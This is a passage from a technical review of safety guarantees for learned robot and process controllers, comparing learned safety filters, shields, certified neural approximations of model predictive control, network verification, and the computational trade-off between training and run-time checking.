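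| Tabbara and colleagues | Robots used in training | 64.1% | 39.8% |
| Tabbara and colleagues | New robots | 64.1% | 49.8% |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems by comparing rows. Violations remain in every test, and only the walking humanoid has almost none.

CrossSafe also shows how slow a learned filter can be. One step took 73.0 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, while the robots were supposed to act every 40 milliseconds. That delay is workable only in simulation, which can pause until the computation finishes. A large pretrained network that encodes the camera images and the robot's pose took 59.8 of the 73.0 milliseconds. If the task policy already used that encoder, the filter would add only about 13 milliseconds.

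### A proven backup with learned dynamics

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, kept the engineered backup controller and learned the dynamics instead. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that outputs a prediction together with an estimate of its uncertainty, which grows where data are scarce. Before each action, the shield makes the following check:

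1. It predicts the state after the proposed action, as an ellipsoid meant to contain the true state with probability 1 − εₜ.
2. It predicts further ellipsoids for up to N steps with the backup controller in charge.
3. It accepts the proposal if every ellipsoid lies in the permitted region and the last one lies in an *invariant set*, a region that the system never leaves under the backup controller.

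If a proposal fails the check, the backup controller takes over and follows the route that the previous check established. Such a route exists because the system starts in the invariant set and each accepted proposal leaves a way back that works with probability at least 1 − εₜ. The chance of failure over a run is at most the sum of the εₜ. With εₜ = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, that sum is 0.1, so the theorem guarantees that a run stays safe with probability at least 0.9. This is weaker than a hard constraint, but none of the purely learned filters above has a proven bound.

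The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Engineers already have a linear backup controller, and an invariant set that holds for the real system despite disturbances and sensor noise.
- The dynamics are smooth enough that small changes in the state or action have limited effects.
- The Gaussian process estimates its own errors correctly, with high probability.
- The predicted states follow a normal distribution closely enough that its higher-order features, such as skew, don't matter.

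Meeting the assumption about the backup controller takes much of the engineering that a learned recovery policy avoids. For a simulated hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the controller from the simulator's dynamics. The requirement for accurate error estimates is not met early in training, when the model has little data, and the shielded agent did commit safety violations during that period.

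The normality assumption is also doubtful in places. In the full version of Goodall and Belardinelli's paper, the predictions for one obstacle task failed a normality test at 13 of 21 time steps. With 5,000 samples, such tests detect small departures, and they consider the fit good enough. But a claim about one case in 10,000 depends on the extremes of the distribution, where small departures matter most. The formula for the ellipsoids adds to the problem because it takes their width from the one-dimensional normal distribution. For εₜ = 0.0001, an ellipsoid of that width gives the intended protection against crossing a single flat boundary, but in four dimensions it contains only about 99.2% of a normal distribution, not 99.99%.

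By the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations on any of the ten tasks. The hopping robot avoided violations by staying upright without hopping. Its shield intervened at every step, and it earned the 1,000 points for staying upright but none for moving forward. The region proven safe was apparently too small for the robot to perform the task.

The check is also slow. Balancing a pole on a cart involves only four state variables, yet choosing one action took from 0.7 seconds with a five-step horizon to 10.4 seconds with a 100-step horizon. A real pole would fall in that time. Verifying the same risk level by random simulation would be even slower because each decision would require about 46,000 simulated runs.

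### Whether one network can catch another's mistakes

A learned critic and recovery policy can together back up a learned task policy, but the recovery policy does not back up the critic, since both have to work to prevent a failure. Suppose the task policy heads into danger in 10% of runs, the critic misses 10% of those cases, and the recovery policy fails in 10% of the cases it receives. If the errors are independent, the system fails in 1.9% of runs. The critic gives no warning in 1% of runs, and the recovery policy fails in another 0.9%.

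The critic can in turn back up the recovery policy, but only if someone or something can act on its warning. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor where recovery is hard to learn. Suppose the recovery policy chooses a bad action in 10% of states and the critic misses 10% of bad actions. If their errors are independent, a bad action goes unnoticed in 1% of states. If both networks are wrong in the same states, it goes unnoticed in 10%, and the critic adds no protection.

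Training makes a recovery policy likely to share the safety critic's errors. In Recovery RL, both learn from the same violations, and the policy learns to minimise the danger the critic predicts. If the critic underestimates the danger of an action, the policy learns to favour that action, and the critic then rates it as safe. In FAITH, the critic's errors pass into the filter during training, and no separate check runs afterwards.

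The breakdown of violations in Recovery RL shows that the critic and the recovery policy don't always fail together. On the block task, the critic usually detected the danger but the recovery policy failed anyway, so a supervisor with enough warning might have helped. Planning with a learned dynamics model also outperformed the recovery network on that task. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates better for the critic's errors, which is plausible because the dynamics model learns from observed movements and not from the critic's predictions.

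Networks are especially likely to share errors in states that are rare in their shared training data. Shithil and Liu therefore built a critic that estimates its own uncertainty as well as the risk, and the recovery policy takes over when either is high. They used the same recovery policy throughout, so only the critic and the switching rule varied. On the real USB task, there were an average of 35 unsafe events per three-hour training session with an ordinary critic. With the new critic, there were 32 when the switch used only the risk estimate, and 15 when it also used the uncertainty.

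Even with the uncertainty estimate, the critic missed 43% of the runs that ended in failure when the objects and cable layouts around the connector were unfamiliar. The recovery policy that takes over may also have no more experience of the situation than the critic. Shithil and Liu reduce that risk by training the recovery policy on 200 human demonstrations of recoveries near failure and keeping its actions close to those demonstrated. The demonstrations give the policy information that doesn't come from the critic, although its reward still does.

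Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, try to keep the machine out of unfamiliar states. They train several dynamics models, and the filter learns to avoid states where the models' predictions differ as well as states that lead to failure. As the machine collects data, the predictions match over a larger region and the filter becomes less restrictive. On two simulated tasks, this cut failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established methods. But models trained on the same data can all wrongly predict that a state is safe, and then the filter will not learn to avoid it.

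Engineers can look for shared errors by testing the recovery policy against actual outcomes. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes such a test for simulated walking robots. The experimenters collect states in which the robot is about to fall and the recovery policy would take over, start the recovery policy from each one, and count how often it prevents the fall. For one robot, this catch rate predicted how well the recovery policy later worked alongside a task policy, but the recovery policy's training score did not. The test takes little computation, but training the recovery policies took between 3 and 10 million simulated steps per robot, and the robots fell during training.

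## How much of the formal guarantee survives in the network?

A proof that a controller is safe covers only the actions that controller takes, so it does not extend to the slightly different actions of a network trained to imitate it. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues, 2023) reviews networks that replace the solver in model predictive control (MPC) and concludes that such a network loses the original guarantees unless engineers design the approximation to preserve them. Engineers usually give the original controller a margin for error and then show that the network's errors stay within it.

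### A margin for the network's errors

At 20 m/s, the car from the earlier examples has to start braking 40 m from the wall. Suppose a network copies this rule but brakes 0.1 s late. The car travels 2 m in that time, which leaves 38 m, and it hits the wall at

√(20² − 2 × 5 × 38) ≈ 4.5 m/s

If the original rule had been to start braking at 42 m, the same delay would have left 40 m and the car would have stopped at the wall. How much margin the car needs depends on its speed and on the kind of error. At 30 m/s, the same delay takes up 3 m. A car that brakes on time from 20 m/s, but at 4.9 m/s² instead of 5, needs only 0.8 m of margin.

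Control engineers call the general method *constraint tightening*. They treat the network's error as a disturbance of limited size and make the original controller stay far enough inside its limits to withstand the worst case. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, work out the margin for MPC. Suppose the network's action never differs from the controller's by more than ε. The effect on the machine then depends on two *Lipschitz constants*, which are limits on a function's rate of change. L_u is the most the next state can change per unit change in the action, and L_x is the most it can change per unit change in the present state.

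One wrong action moves the next state by at most L_u ε. At each later step, the existing deviation can grow by a factor of L_x, and a new error can add another L_u ε. After n steps, the deviation is therefore at most

rₙ = L_u ε (1 + L_x + … + L_xⁿ⁻¹) = L_u ε (L_xⁿ − 1)/(L_x − 1)

The controller must plan so that the state predicted n steps ahead is inside every limit by at least rₙ. If the end of the plan also meets some further conditions, a controller that has a feasible plan at the start will have one at every later step, even though the network chooses the actions.

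The margin reduces what the controller can do. The main example in Alsmeier and colleagues' paper is a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations that must each stay between 0.05 and 0.45 mol/L. The controller sets the concentration of one chemical in the feed, between 1.00 and 1.50 mol/L. Because the network may be wrong by up to 0.05, the controller can plan only with feeds from 1.05 to 1.45, which is a fifth less than the full range. Here L_x is 1.11 and L_u is 0.05. With a small allowance for noise, the margin on each concentration reaches about 0.05 at the ninth predicted step, so the permitted range there is a quarter narrower.

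When L_x is above 1, the margin grows exponentially with the planning horizon. In another of their examples, with a drone moving vertically, the margin for a 30-step horizon removed 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the velocity range.

*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) limits this growth by assuming that feedback can steer the machine back towards its planned path, so that old deviations shrink as new ones arise. Its controller regulates a simpler reactor, with two state variables, and plans 180 steps ahead. It tolerates a network error of 0.0051 in a coolant flow that ranges from 0 to 2. The paper calculates that an earlier method based on Lipschitz constants would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which is too small for any network to achieve.

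### Testing whether the errors stay within the margin

Hertneck and colleagues also introduced a statistical test of whether a trained network stays within its margin:

1. Pick a random starting state from which the original controller has a feasible plan.
2. Simulate the machine under the network's control until it reaches a small region around its target.
3. At every step, also compute the MPC's action and compare the two.
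4. Count the run as a pass only if the difference never exceeds the allowed error.

A simple controller with its own proof can take over in the final region, so a finite simulation is enough to cover a run of any length. Errors within a run are related, but the starting states are independent, so each run counts as one independent trial. If a share m of p runs passes, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

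true share ≥ m − √( ln(2/δ) / 2p )

In their experiment, 99.87% of 34,980 runs passed. At 99% confidence the subtracted term is 0.0087, so at least 99% of runs from random starting states would pass. Constraint tightening makes every passing run safe. The roughly 45 runs that failed may also have been safe, because an error larger than the margin doesn't always break a constraint. The network needed 3 ms per decision and the MPC 0.71 s, but the whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core PC.

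The 99% confidence applies to a single test. Under the procedure, engineers can add runs until the network passes, or retrain it and test again. Each attempt gives an inadequate network another chance to pass by luck. With ten attempts and a 1% chance each time, the probability that an inadequate network passes at least once could approach 10%.

*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to a power tool that tightens bolts with up to 40 hammer blows a second. The controller has to set the motor torque every millisecond so that the hammer lands squarely and does not rebound into the end of its groove. On a desktop processor, exact MPC took 115.9 ms per decision on average and the network took 0.24 ms, but the network's slowest decision took 1.64 ms and missed the 1 ms deadline. On the test rig's microcontroller,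 the network and the rest of the control software ran at the required 1,000 updates a second.

In 97.99% of 35,000 simulated test trajectories, the network stayed within 2% of the MPC's output throughout. Subtracting the Hoeffding margin of 0.0087 again gives a compliance rate of at least 0.971 at 99% confidence. This bound is conservative, and an exact binomial calculation on the same counts would give about 0.978.

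In this test, the network complies if it stays within 2% of the MPC, which does not guarantee safety. The MPC's constraints are not tightened to absorb a 2% error, and its limits on the hammer's position are soft, so it can plan to exceed them at a penalty. If each test trajectory covers one blow, a compliance rate of 0.971 would also allow the network to differ from the MPC by more than 2% about once a second. Still, over 40 simulated blows, neither the MPC nor the network drove the hammer past its limit, while a conventional speed controller did so repeatedly.

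The test is harder to pass on more complex machines. In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (Nubert, Köhler and colleagues, 2020), a network controlled a real robot arm using 11 inputs: the angles and speeds of four joints and the three coordinates of a target. The network had about five million parameters and trained on about 50 million examples, yet it met the error bound at only about 90% of sampled points. If errors at successive steps were independent, only 35% of ten-step runs would meet the bound at every step. Errors at neighbouring steps are usually related, so the true share is probably higher, but Nubert and colleagues acknowledge that 90% is not enough for a high-probability guarantee on whole runs. They saw no failures in the experiments they reported.

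Even a successful test of this kind falls far short of a hard constraint. To show at 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, engineers need enough runs without a failure that such a record would have at most a 1% chance at that rate:

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≈ ln(100)/10⁻⁶ ≈ 4.6 million

That is about 130 times as many runs as Hertneck and colleagues used, and all of them must be independent. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 6.6 million runs. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not depend on how rare failures are, would require more than two trillion.

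### Covering the state space with training points

Alsmeier and colleagues replace the random test with a proof that the network's error is small everywhere. The proof works because a network that is accurate at one state must also be fairly accurate at nearby states if neither its output nor the MPC's changes quickly between them.

Take any state x and a training state x\* at distance r from it. Between the two, the MPC's action changes by at most L_MPC r and the network's by at most L_NN r, where L_MPC and L_NN are their Lipschitz constants. If the network's error at training states is at most ε_D, then

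error at x ≤ ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN) r

To keep this below the allowed error ε, every state must have a training state within the *coverage radius*

r = (ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN)

For the four-state reactor, the allowed error is 0.05 and the training error can be up to 0.01, which leaves 0.04. The Lipschitz constants are 3.153 for the MPC and 3.5 for the network, so the radius is 0.04/6.653, or 0.0060. Covering the region where the MPC has a feasible plan took 6,417,883 training points, and the MPC had to solve its optimisation at every one. The network makes up for that computation only after millions of decisions.

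The researchers could directly enforce a limit on the network's constant. Each layer can stretch a change in its input by at most a certain factor, and the product of these factors is an upper bound on the constant for the whole network. Whenever a training step pushed this bound above 3.5, they scaled the weights down.

In 100 simulated runs with 16,000 decisions, no constraint failed and the largest error was 0.00086, about a sixtieth of what the design allowed. The certificate was far more conservative than these runs required, partly because designers must choose ε_D before training. The largest error on the training data was 0.0014. If the designers had known this in advance, the radius would have been 0.0073, and about 2.9 million points would have been enough.

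That saving is large because the number of points grows as (R/r)ⁿ, where R is the width of the region and n is the number of state variables. Halving the radius for the reactor would require 16 times as many points. Each concentration has a permitted range of 0.4, about 67 times the radius, so a fifth state variable with the same range would multiply the number of points by about 67. At the same ratio, a drone with 12 state variables would need nearly 10²² points.

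The MPC's Lipschitz constant is the weakest part of the certificate. The proof requires an upper bound on how fast the MPC's action can change anywhere, but Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the constant by measuring the rate of change at 10,000 points. The rate could be higher between those points. If it reached 10, the error bound there would be about 0.09, nearly twice the allowed 0.05. They also used a grid of sampled states to estimate the region that the training points had to cover. The method as they applied it therefore depends partly on sampling, although the theorem does not.

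The theorem also has regularity conditions. The MPC's response can change form where a different limit starts to restrict its plan, for example when an actuator reaches its maximum. Each state therefore needs a nearby training point where the same limits apply, and Alsmeier and colleagues note that dense coverage alone does not ensure this. If several plans are possible, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, the analysis assumes that the controller chooses consistently as the state changes. The states where the response isn't smooth must also have zero total volume. With continuously distributed noise at every step, the machine then has zero probability of landing exactly on one. The theorem therefore guarantees that the network satisfies the constraints with probability one ("almost surely").

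### Proving properties of a trained network

Formal verification starts with the finished network and needs no training points. A verifier takes a region of inputs and a property, such as "the car brakes hard enough". It tries either to prove that the property holds throughout the region or to find a *counterexample*, an input in the region where the property fails.

Verifying a network is hard in the worst case. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we knew which units were on and which were off, the network would reduce to a linear formula and be easy to check. But 50 undecided units have about 10¹⁵ possible on/off combinations. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that shows why no verifier is likely to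 be fast on every network. Each network encodes a 3-SAT problem, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. The network can produce a certain output only if such a choice exists. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm does.

Verifiers avoid checking most of the combinations by calculating bounds. For instance, if a ReLU unit's input z lies between −1 and 3, its output is at least z and at most ¾(z + 1). *Linear bound propagation* passes these linear bounds through the network layer by layer to get limits on the final output. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into smaller parts and calculates bounds for each. The leading tools in the 2026 competition do this on graphics processors.

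The size of network that verifiers can handle depends on what they have to check. The competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the verifiers only had to check whether its answer for a particular image could change when some or all of the pixels changed by limited amounts. A hard constraint on a machine has to hold throughout the state space. The competition's test problems of that kind come from a toolkit called cersyve. Their networks have about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and their machines have two to six state variables, compared with 45 for the simulated humanoid mentioned earlier.

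In some of the test problems, the network predicts the solution of an optimisation problem, as in amortization. One such network sets the operating point of an electricity grid, and the verifier has to show that the worst violation of the grid's physical limits stays within a tolerance. Even this property covers only variations around a given pattern of demand.

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, though this may make them worse at their task. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to give answers that are provably stable under small changes to an image. At the larger of two sizes of change, the classifiers correctly labelled 57% of the images in a standard ten-category test, whereas ordinary networks get well over 90% right. The verifier could prove that the answer was both correct and stable for only about 35% of the images. Across six such networks, it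 could neither prove nor disprove stability within 1,000 seconds on 5% of 60,000 problems.

Verification can also establish that a learned control barrier function h, which should be non-negative on the states to keep, is valid. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, prove two statements about a network that represents h:

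- At every state outside the permitted region, h is negative.
- At every permitted state where h is non-negative, some available action keeps the rate of change of h at or above −αh.

Together, these two statements mean that from any state where h is non-negative, some sequence of actions keeps the machine safe forever. The second statement involves the slope of h as well as its value, so Vertovec and colleagues extended bound propagation to the network's gradient. Their program divides the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and bounds the network, its gradient and the machine's dynamics on each one. If the bounds prove both statements there, the program moves to the next triangle. If they disprove either statement, h is not a valid barrier function. Otherwise the program splits the triangle in two and repeats the calculation. Most of the splitting happens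 where h or the condition on its rate of change is close to zero.

They proved all six of their test functions valid on a gaming graphics card. The number of units in a network is a poor guide to the difficulty of the proof. The fastest proof took 1.7 seconds, for a network with two layers of 64 units, but another network of the same size took 2,147 seconds and required three million regions. A larger network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds. An older solver took 635 and 1,820 seconds on two of the smaller problems and ran out of time on two others.

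Verifying a barrier function proves only that a safe action exists, and a filter still has to find one at each step. To run a policy without a filter, engineers must verify the policy too. In the cersyve problems, each network combines a policy, a model of the machine and a learned certificate, and the verifier must prove that the policy keeps the machine inside the certified set from every state in that set. Such a proof would remove the filter's computation at each step while keeping the hard constraint, but so far it is an option only for small systems.

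Verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked the required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and 3,164 correct ones, while an unfinished tool gave 955 faulty answers. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, whereas a deployed network computes with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of requiring tools to produce proofs of their positive verdicts, which a separate program could then check.

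### What the guarantees assume

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the model of the machine is right. Suppose engineers prove that a car always stops before hitting a wall, assuming it can brake at 5 m/s². If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², a car that starts braking 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s hits it at 8.9 m/s. The proof is still correct for a car that brakes at 5 m/s², but it doesn't apply on the wet road. For one of the competition's drone problems, the model is itself a neural network trained to approximate the drone's dynamics, so the verifier proves a property of that approximation.

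Engineers can allow for known differences between the model and the machine by enlarging the margin. Nubert and colleagues divided their error allowance into one part for the model and another for the network. In their measurements, the real arm departed from its predicted motion by at most 0.06, and they designed for 0.1. The arm still sometimes exceeded its acceleration limits, which they attribute mainly to measurement noise that they had left out of the design and to a feedback term that amplified it. On the real impact wrench, the spring angle at impact settled at about 0.16 radians instead of the intended 0.20, probably also because the model was inaccurate.

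A statistical guarantee also assumes that the machine's starting states will be distributed as they were in the tests. Hertneck and colleagues drew their test states uniformly from the feasible region. If the 1% of states that lead to failure were all in one corner of that region, a reactor that always started from those states would fail every time, even though the claim of 99% was true.

The table ranks the guarantees from strongest to weakest. Each one holds only if the model matches the conditions in which the machine will operate. If a guarantee relies on tests, the distribution of test cases must also match those conditions.

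| What the guarantee covers | Methods | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every run, under a stated model | A verified policy and certificate, as in the cersyve problems; a verified barrier function with a run-time filter (Vertovec and colleagues) | Practical only for small systems; the verifier may contain errors |
| Almost every run, under regularity conditions | Coverage certificate (Alsmeier and colleagues) | The MPC's Lipschitz constant and the region to cover are estimates from samples |
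| A stated share of runs | Statistical validation (Hertneck and colleagues; Benazet and colleagues, for closeness to the MPC only) | The remaining runs may fail |
| Training states only | Alternating imitation and safety steps, as in the racing experiments | No guarantee in any other state |
| Test results only | The robot arm's network (Nubert and colleagues) | No proven bound on the failure rate |

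## When is paying in training cheaper than checking each decision?

A network that keeps enough of the original guarantee still has to save more computation than its training used. If it saves the same amount at every decision, the two are equal after

N = training cost / saving per decision

decisions. When the network replaces an online controller, the saving is the difference between their computing times. When a network already chooses the actions and further training only lets engineers remove a safety filter, the saving is the filter's computing time.

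### The break-even point for a reactor

Alsmeier and colleagues report the figures needed to work this out for their certified reactor controller. They ran the MPC at 6,417,883 states to produce the training data. At its average of 20.73 ms per solution, that is about 37 hours of solver time. The network takes 0.59 ms and therefore saves 20.14 ms per decision, so

N = 133,043 s / 0.02014 s ≈ 6.6 million decisions

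The controller acts every 30 seconds, so a single reactor would take about 6.3 years to make that many decisions. A thousand identical reactors sharing one network would take 2.3 days.

This calculation leaves out training the network, which took 50 passes through the data. It also leaves out a preliminary grid of 194,481 points, which would add about an hour at the same speed. All the timings come from one laptop and would change with another machine or a faster solver.

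The break-even number of decisions is close to the number of training examples, because each example takes one run of the MPC and each later decision avoids one. When the network's own computing time is negligible, the two numbers are equal however slow the MPC is, because a slower MPC increases the time spent on each example and the time saved on each decision by the same factor.

Validation can add a lot of computing time to training. Hertneck and colleagues' procedure for a simpler reactor, including the statistical test, took about 500 hours on a four-core PC, and their network saves about 0.71 s per decision. These savings make up for the initial computation after about 2.5 million decisions if the procedure used one core, or 10 million if it used all four.

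### Meeting a deadline

The reactor gains little from this saving because its MPC computes for about 20 ms and then waits almost 30 seconds, leaving the processor idle more than 99.9% of the time. Using the network would save less than six hours of processor time per reactor each year, or about 5,900 hours across a thousand reactors.

Total computation matters much less when the controller has a deadline. Alsmeier and colleagues' vertically moving drone acts every 50 ms. Its MPC takes 41.79 ms on average, but the slowest solution took 213.98 ms, more than four cycles. The network never took more than 1.98 ms. By the same formula, the drone's network starts to save computation overall after about 1.25 million decisions, or 17 hours of flight. But even a drone that flew for only an hour would need the network, or a faster processor or solver, because the MPC can't always respond in time. The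 impact wrench is a clearer case, since its MPC had 1 ms to respond and needed over 100 ms on average.

De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, faced a similar gap with a pendulum attached to a rotating arm, which the controller has to swing upright as fast as possible and keep there. The MPC could make only 1.4 decisions a second, whereas their network made 1,000 and brought the real pendulum upright along nearly the same path.

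Training data also takes a long time to generate with an MPC this slow. At 1.4 solutions a second, a million examples would take more than eight days on one processor. With DAgger, many of these solutions are computed for states the network already handles well. De Baecke and colleagues instead train the network to predict how much time remains until the pendulum is upright. If the network is steering well, this prediction falls by one time step at every step. The program runs the MPC to find the right action only when the prediction stalls or jumps, which probably means something has gone wrong. This method matched DAgger's performance with less than half the data and about a third of the training time.

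They still pass the network's output through a safety filter. The filter is fast compared with the MPC, so removing it would save almost no time and would lose the filter's guarantee.

### Filters with little left to save

In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) replace most of a control barrier filter's calls to its quadratic-program solver with a formula. At the solution, some constraints are *active*, meaning that the action is exactly at their limit. If the filter has identified the active constraints, it can treat them as equations and compute the action directly. With one constraint, this gives the correction that Yang and colleagues used for their navigating robot.

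The difficulty is finding the active constraints. In one of Mestres and colleagues' simulations, three drones fly among 16 obstacles, with 54 safety constraints, 18 limits on the controls and nine control variables. Under the paper's assumptions, at most nine constraints can be active at once, which still leaves nearly 100 billion combinations.

The program guesses that the active constraints are the same as at the previous step, which avoids searching through the possible combinations. It computes the action from the formula, then checks that every constraint in the guess pushes the action away from the proposal and that the action satisfies all the other constraints. If both checks pass, the action is exactly the one a solver would find. Otherwise the program calls the solver.

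With the drones, the guess failed on 112 of 2,000 steps, and on average the filter ran 6.74 times as fast as one that always called the solver. In a simulation of an aircraft's roll and yaw, the program had to search for the active constraints on 8 of 3,000 steps.

Mestres and colleagues also timed a version that tries the combinations one by one, on 500 random problems of each size. It was faster than the solver with few constraints and many control variables, but slower with many constraints and few control variables. The method based on guessing can use whichever is faster when its guess fails. Its slowest decisions still include a full search or solver call, so a lower average time doesn't guarantee that the filter meets a tight deadline.

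The faster a filter runs, the less computation removing it saves. Suppose that training a policy to act safely without its filter takes an extra 37 hours of computation. If the filter takes 1.3 ms per decision, the average for a single backup rollout in Kim and colleagues' tests, the extra training breaks even after about 100 million decisions, or two months of continuous operation at 20 decisions a second. If a formula reduces the filter's time to 0.01 ms, the training breaks even after 13 billion decisions, or 21 years at the same rate.

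The formula also makes training with a filter faster. Yang and colleagues used one constraint at a time because calling a solver throughout training was impractical. When Mestres and colleagues repeated that kind of training with several obstacles, their method shortened each iteration, and the improvement grew with the number of obstacles.

### What happens when something changes

The break-even formula assumes the network stays in use long enough. Suppose the car from the earlier examples moves to a wet road, where it can brake at 4 m/s² instead of 5. An engineer can update its filter by changing one number in v²/2b, and at 20 m/s the car then starts braking 50 m from the wall instead of 40. A network trained on the old rule would still start braking at 40 m. To correct this, engineers have to generate new examples, retrain the network and repeat whatever tests or proofs supported the old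 one.

Training a neural network to approximate model predictive control (MPC) requires a dataset. Hose, Brunzema and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization*, estimate that generating one for a complex machine can easily take tens of thousands of processor-core hours. Engineers usually adjust an MPC's model, objective and constraints several times before it works well on the real machine, and every adjustment requires a new dataset. Hose and colleagues think this is one reason so few fast-moving robots use these networks.

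A filter and an unfiltered network differ in which changes affect them.

| Change | Filter with an explicit model | Network without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Different limit | Edit the limit and recheck or recompute the safe set | New data, retraining and validation |
| Different dynamics | Update the model and recheck or recompute the safe set | New data, retraining and validation |
| New task, same constraint | None | Retraining and validation |
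| Policy retrained for other reasons | None | Validation, and retraining if it fails |

The filter's advantage is most reliable in the last two rows, because its guarantee doesn't depend on which policy proposes the actions. But changing the filter's constraint can take more work than editing a number. A shield's table has to be recomputed, a new barrier function may be hard to find, and a learned safety critic has to be retrained much like a policy.

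Hose and colleagues avoid some of the retraining with a second network. It predicts how the MPC's action would change if each parameter changed slightly. If θ₀ stands for the parameters used in training and θ for the new ones, the controller computes

action = original action + predicted sensitivity × (θ − θ₀)

An automatic search then adjusts θ by trying different values on the real machine. About 20 experiments were enough to correct for differences between the simulation and the hardware, both for a pole balanced on a cart and for a robot that balances on one wheel. The search penalises runs that break the cart's position limit, but doesn't prevent them.

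This correction is a straight-line approximation, so it becomes less accurate as the change gets larger. Applied to the car's braking distance, it would add 8 m for each 1 m/s² of lost braking. At 4 m/s², the car would start braking at 48 m when it needs 50 m, and would hit the wall at 4 m/s. At 3 m/s², it would start at 56 m when it needs almost 67 m, and would hit the wall at 8 m/s. De Baecke and colleagues add that computing accurate sensitivities makes training require much more computation.

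### Policies that take the constraint as an input

Engineers can also train one network for a range of constraints and specify at run time which one applies. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (2025) does this in a controller for type 1 diabetes. It adds the changing parameters of the MPC's objective and constraints to the network's inputs, so a change within the trained range needs no retraining.

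However, training has to cover the extra inputs, and *Safety Meets Speed* (2025) warns that the amount of data needed grows combinatorially. If an adjustable safety limit for the reactor needed the same coverage as a fifth concentration, solver time would rise from 37 hours to more than 100 days.

Reinforcement learning researchers have tested this idea mostly with expected-cost constraints, where the input is the budget. Most methods that learn from recorded data train for one fixed budget, but *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a single policy for several. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) extends this to simulated robots with up to three budgets at once: one for collisions or leaving a permitted area, one for moving too fast and one for moving too slowly.

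After each step, CORMA's program subtracts that step's costs from the remaining budgets. A separate network for each constraint estimates how much reward the robot can earn within that constraint's budget. Another network combines the estimates into a target, and the policy chooses an action to match it. A target that is too high leads the policy to exceed the budgets.

Ni and colleagues tested the policy on nine tasks with combinations of budgets that were not in its training data. The policy kept every average cost within budget on all nine. A simpler network that received the budgets as additional inputs exceeded at least one budget on every task, and its worst cost averaged 1.85 times the budget. The simpler network earned only slightly more reward, 85.2 compared with the policy's 82.4.

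The new budgets were close to the old ones, though, differing by at most 5% in a root-mean-square average over the three budgets. If only one budget changed, it could change by at most 8.7%, for example from 20 to 21.7. On one drone task, Ni and colleagues tested average differences of up to 15%, which they call "severe", and the policy still stayed within its budgets. But even with budget combinations from the training data, the policy exceeded a budget in 4 of 30 cases, by up to 9%.

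*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) makes the constraint an input to a learned safety filter instead of to the policy. The user supplies an image of a situation to avoid, such as objects in a forbidden part of a table. A network measures how closely the current situation resembles that image, and this similarity determines the safety margin. During training, the program picks random images from its recorded data and treats each as a constraint, so the safety critic and recovery policy learn to avoid many different situations.

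In a simulated driving task, the recovery policy kept the car safe in 92.4% of runs from 250 starting states known to be safe. A filter trained for one fixed constraint did so in 90.8%. The difference is four runs, so the flexible recovery policy did about as well as the specialised filter. Both failed in more than 7% of runs, although a perfect filter would have kept the car safe in all of them.

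Training on a wider variety of constraints made the filter more accurate. When Agrawal and colleagues trained it on nine representative situations instead of the full range, its accuracy at telling safe states from unsafe ones fell from 94.2% to 84.5%, averaged over the two classes. On a real robot arm sweeping objects across a table, the flexible filter detected a forbidden region lying between two others, which three separately trained filters all missed. The user can also change how close the robot may come to the forbidden situation by adjusting a threshold, without retraining the filter.

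All these images were of the kind the system had seen in training. Agrawal and colleagues leave constraints outside the training data as an open problem.

A policy can generalize further when new rules combine familiar parts. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) writes instructions in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "reach A, then B, and never enter C". It splits each instruction into steps, each with something to reach and something to avoid, and a single policy carries them out in order. In simulated navigation tasks, the policy followed instructions it had never encountered. This is evidence that it can combine known rules, but not that it can obey a new kind of rule, because it already knew how to reach and avoid things.

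### How the costs grow

Suppose M identical machines each make f decisions per second, and the constraint, dynamics and task stay the same for T seconds. Training uses less computation than checking if

M × f × T × saving per decision > training cost

For ten of the reactors, the network breaks even after about 230 days. If the plant's operators change the concentration limits every six months, it never breaks even, because each change restarts that period.

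| What increases | Computation for online control or checking | Computation for training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of identical machines | Grows in proportion | Stays the same |
| Number of state variables | Depends on the method; exponential for a grid | Exponential if the training data must cover every state |
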